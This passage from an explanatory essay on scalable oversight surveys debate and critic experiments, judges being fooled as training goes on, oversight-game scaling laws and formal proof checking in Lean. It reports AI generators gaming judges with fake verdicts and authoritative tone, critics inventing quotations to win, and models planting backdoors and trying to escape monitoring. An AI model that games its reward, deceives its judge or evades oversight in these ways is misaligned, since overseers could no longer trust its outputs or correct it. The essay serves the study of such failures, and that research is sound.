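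Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. In the programming tests, a second consultant did not help the way a critic did. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The strongest models also did different tasks from the others, so general ability might explain the results instead. The June 2026 revision of a related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds a mathematics test and describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

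With a good critic, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. That is fine as long as the critic gives its honest opinion. This critic was free to agree with the generator, but one rewarded for every rejection has a reason to object to everything.

Checking claims badly can also mislead a judge. In a small experiment from 2026, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The judge could not read the descriptions of the continents, but it could ask another model whether they supported particular claims.

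| Number of claims checked | Dishonest debater wins, large judge | Dishonest debater wins, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the large judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the harm came from having only a few checks. Sometimes the checker's answer was misleading. One judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty was paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the checker answered no, which made the honest debater appear to be lying. The small judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater on the actual question.

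### Training a generator against a critic

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection as a low-compute substitute for training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering 28 questions in programming, logic and formal mathematics. In programming, selecting the answers that a weak judge liked best made the generator win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic largely fixed this. Also selecting the critiques that worked best on the judge made hardly any difference, though 28 questions may be too few to detect a small benefit.

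Training can optimize a model much more strongly than choosing the best of 20 answers can. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first debate training that clearly made a judge more accurate. But the debaters argued about a text that the judge could not see. The researchers also assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment could not show whether a generator that chooses its own answers would learn to choose correct ones.

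Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in the experiment that produced the 128 solution. They trained one model as both the generator, which solved contest-style mathematics problems, and the critic, which argued against the solutions. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where it supplied the reward.

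Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also took mathematical shortcuts, wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Some of the generator's success in misleading the judge came from the fake remarks, which developers could presumably filter out, rather than from false mathematics that was hard to detect.

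With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they had been at the start. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained close to that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference. Two percentage points is a small gain, and the estimate rests on three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the key. The stability matters more. In a task without an answer key, developers would not see accuracy falling and would not know when to stop training.

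The critic also had to keep learning. In preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result, but a generator has far more chances to adapt to a fixed critic over a long training run than when one answer is chosen from 20.

### Whether being right was the easier way to win

In another, more direct test of this question, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed clumsily, and in one solution it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later in training, both with and without a critic, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as generators without the instruction. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

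But without a critic, the generator went on to fool the judge, as it had in the main experiment. At first, being right was apparently the easier way to get more reward. Once the generator had learned to solve the problems it was able to solve, fooling the judge may have been the easiest way to get more reward on the rest.

Tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, a generator that learned from the answer key did noticeably worse on unseen problems, while one that learned from the judge's approval kept more of its reward. Different problems need different mathematics, but a fake verdict can work on any of them. A generator could therefore learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

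In another test, the researchers trained only the critic and rewarded it based on the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When it was rewarded instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the model could evidently recognise the truth without being able to persuade the judge of it. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too random for the critic to learn from.

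### When the critic fools the judge

The main experiment worked only because the critic had to be brief. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will tend to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. A critic can explain in 150 words that the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, but it might need more to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof.

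The critic's standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped, but it also objected to ambiguities in the wording of the problem.

The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply in an extra round helped the weakened judge produce a generator nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge produced without that round, although the generator used its reply to make accusations in capital letters.

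In another team's 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version with more rounds, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

That team used an easier set of problems, which their model could mostly solve from the start, and limited the model's reasoning to make the task harder. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real mistakes to find and can win mainly by inventing them. Their main judge was a small model, and Kenton and colleagues saw similar bluffing when they weakened their own judge. The critic had the last word in both teams' main experiments, so speaking order cannot explain the difference. Nobody has yet varied problem difficulty,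 judge strength and critique length one at a time to see which matters most.

The generator's accuracy still improved in the other team's experiment, and with the small judge it improved more than in consultancy. Accuracy can improve even when the critic persuades the judge to reject most correct solutions. If the judge rejects 90% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones, for example, correct solutions still earn a reward twice as often (20% against 10%), so training continues to favour them. A critic that makes the judge too strict therefore does less harm to the generator's training than a generator that makes the judge too lenient. But a judge that rejects most correct solutions is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is right.

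## Whether the problem grows as generators outgrow their judges

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could solve about as many of the problems as the generator could at the start of training. Developers will want to use generators that are much more capable than their judges. A more capable generator finds right answers more easily, but it may also write more convincing wrong answers. Whether the problem grows depends on which of these abilities improves faster.

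One way to compare them is to count how many attempts a generator needs for each. This table uses invented numbers and assumes that the judge accepts every right answer:

| | Attempts per right answer | Attempts per convincing falsehood | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Stronger generator | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Stronger generator, harder question | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

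The weak generator produces ten convincing wrong answers for every correct one. If developers train it on the judge's verdicts, it will learn from far more answers that fooled the judge than answers that solved the problem.

The stronger generator fools the same judge more often, producing 50 convincing falsehoods in 1,000 attempts instead of 10. But it also produces 100 right answers instead of one, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are now right. The judge's false-positive rate has risen from 1% to nearly 6%, and someone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the problem had become worse.

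A right answer takes 1,000 times as many attempts on the harder question as on the easier one, but a convincing wrong answer takes no more, so only about one accepted answer in 500 is right. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that generators exploited their judges only on hard problems.

As generators improve, they can handle questions that were once too hard for them. But developers will then ask harder ones, because they need the most help with those. There will probably always be some questions like the one in the last row, so it matters how many attempts it takes to produce a convincing falsehood and what determines that number.

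### The gap account and the judge account

On the *gap account*, how badly training fools the judge depends on the capability gap between generator and judge. A judge that works well today will become easier to fool as generators improve, so developers will have to keep upgrading their judges just to keep up. On the *judge account*, it depends on the judge's own quality, so a good judge stays hard to fool even when a much better generator writes the answers.

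Most experiments cannot separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the gap between judge and generator. Kenton and colleagues found that the generator learned to fool a weakened judge faster (though an extra round of debate helped), but weakening a judge also widens the gap. Separating the two effects requires pairing several generators with several judges, so that in some pairings the better judge has the smaller lead over its generator.

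Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems. The generators were two small Qwen models, which could solve 33% and 61% of the test problems before training. Eight small judge models read the solutions without seeing the correct answer and gave a one-word verdict on whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge leaned towards "yes". Wang tested 12 pairings of generator and judge, with two to four training runs each.

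The generators learned to convince the judges, but no pairing raised average accuracy on the test problems by more than four percentage points, and with one of the weaker judges, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger generator improved by about five points. Most of the wrong solutions that convinced a judge were fluent and contained an ordinary mistake. In one that the best judge accepted, the generator correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

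Wang measured a judge's quality by how well it could tell a generator's right answers from its wrong ones before training. Better judges were fooled less deeply (correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between how deeply a judge was fooled and its lead over the generator was weaker and could be due to chance (−0.30, interval −0.80 to 0.34).

Wang had also planned two direct comparisons. In both, the judge with the larger lead was the worse judge. In the table, a judge is "half fooled" when its false-positive rate has risen halfway from its starting value to 100%.

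| | Judge | Generator | Judge's size ÷ generator's | False-positive rate before training | Late in training | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison A | Qwen 3B | Qwen 0.5B | 6.3 | 27% | 86% | 26 |
| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B | 4.9 | 22% | 54% | 90 |
| Comparison B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 0.5B | 3.1 | 45% | 99% | 19 |
| | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B | 2.0 | 36% | 78% | 37 |

If the problem depended on the gap in ability between judge and generator, the judge with the larger lead should have taken at least as long to fool as the other judge. Instead, in both comparisons, the generator learned to fool it sooner and to a greater extent.

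This is only weak evidence for the judge account. The models were small, and every judge was at least as large as its generator except one, which could still solve about as many problems as its generator. The experiment therefore barely tests the most important case, in which the generator is far more capable than the judge. With only two generators, Wang also could not formally separate the two accounts, because better judges usually had larger leads over their generators too. Wang cites earlier work in which more capable systems exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes suddenly once they passed a threshold, and testing two sizes of generator cannot rule that out.

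A judge's quality also depends partly on the generator it is judging. Four of the judges worked with both generators, and before training all four accepted more of the larger generator's wrong answers, by 6 to 11 percentage points. Training then removed any consistent difference. Quality depends on the question too, since a model that checks school arithmetic well may judge research mathematics badly. If generators move to questions their judges understand less well, both accounts predict that the judges will be fooled more.

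### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap. They had up to 14 models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade it. Each model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an evader. If the overseer's rating is O and the evader's is E, then

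chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E − O)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena ranking. Skill at a particular game may rise quickly or slowly with general ability, or stop rising. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is much more capable at everything else.

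In debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the evaders. More capable models were better judges but no better as debaters, probably because each debater faced an opponent trying just as hard to win. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, more capable models did better in both roles, with a larger gain as villagers than as killers.

In the third game, one model (the evader) hid a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that a particular input triggers, in a program, and another model (the overseer) inspected the program. The result looks worse for oversight, because evaders' ratings rose faster with general ability than overseers' did. But the more capable evaders were only better at making backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of less capable evaders.

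In the fourth game, a simulated AI system tried to escape from a company while another system monitored it. More capable models were better at monitoring but hardly better at escaping.

Engels and colleagues calculated from the fitted trends that oversight generally becomes less likely to succeed as the gap grows. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. Debate's lead is misleading because guessing almost never wins the other games, but a debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so 52% is barely better than chance. These estimates are extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart. All the models are long out of date, and they followed instructions to deceive instead of learning to do so through training.

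Developers might keep the gap between overseer and model small by using a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly more capable one. Suppose the final model is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer, and both sides' ratings rise in step with general ability. If the game gives overseers an 800-point head start, the first overseer is effectively 400 points behind when it oversees the final model directly, and it succeeds 9% of the time. With three steps of 400 points, each overseer is effectively 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time, so all three succeed 75% of the time (0.91^3). Without the head start, the chance of success is about 0.1% in one step and slightly less in three, so the chain doesn't help.

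A chain is therefore useful only in games where an overseer has an advantage over an equally capable evader. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but if one overseer approves a deceptive model, that model becomes the next overseer, and the later steps may fail too.

### When a program checks the proof

Some judges are no easier for a capable generator to fool than for a weak one. One is a proof checker, a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post by Taylor (2026) on the mathematics blog Xena, describes Lean as the most popular such language among mathematicians. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, however capable the generator is. Optimizing against such a judge therefore produces either correct proofs or no accepted proofs, and no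 row in the table of attempts would contain a convincing falsehood.

Obfuscated arguments also stop being a problem, because nobody has to find the bad line in a long proof. A computer checks all 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The programmer Adam Langley writes in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters in principle, not its contents.

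On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts after an internal model had produced solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so manuscripts can arrive much faster than mathematicians can referee them. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn ones did.

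But Lean checks only the statement it receives. Of 290 theorems in the release that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

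A formal statement can also differ from what its author meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would notice this mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a typo required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

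The letter problem could go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone translates it into Lean but leaves out letter 9, and so asks only how many different piles letters 1 to 7 could form. Lean would accept a valid proof that the answer is 128. The judge now has to check the question instead of the solution. If a person sets the formal question in advance, the generator cannot exploit this, but if the generator also writes the question, it may learn to write easy ones.

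Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. In November 2026, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. That makes sense for this theorem, since a mistake in the list would probably make the statement false and so impossible to prove. But a working proof would be poor evidence if a mistake could make the statement trivial.

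Proof checkers are also software and can have bugs. In 2026, AI agents became good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs. In response, users can now run a proof through several kernels, including one written by Claude under close supervision, which has its own formal proof of consistency (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in every kernel it went through. The kernels are less likely to share a mistake than juries of language models are, because they were written separately or in different programming languages. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used the verified kernel to check it. The kernel's creator, Joachim Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being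 asked to.

### Which questions a program can check

Mathematics is the easiest case, because mathematicians already try to state their questions exactly. Until recently, most of them didn't use a proof checker because writing formal proofs took too much work. Taylor now offers instructions for verifying a paper, which he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use. More capable generators therefore increase the number of questions on which nobody can fool the judge.

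They may also add definitions faster than people can check them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that formalizing everything as quickly as possible is more likely to do lasting damage than good.

Software is the next candidate. A proof can cover every input, but tests cover only some, so the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment could pass their judges' tests and still be wrong. The obstacle was again the amount of work. According to Langley, engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel, as on designing and writing it. But de Moura reported in his talk *Lean* (2026) that by early 2026 a general-purpose AI system had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct for every possible input.

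Compression suits this method because the main requirement is short: decompressing a compressed file should return the original. It is much harder to write down exactly what a hospital's booking system should do, or what makes a web page easy to use. A proof would show that the program meets the written requirements, but people would still have to judge whether those were the right ones.

For many other questions, a program can check only part of the answer. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, it could confirm that the statistics follow from the data, but not that the researchers recorded the data honestly or that a study has no serious flaw. It could check the load calculations for a bridge, but somebody would have to inspect the steel. Nobody has formally defined what makes an essay insightful or a research plan promising, so for those questions developers still need a judge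 who can be fooled.
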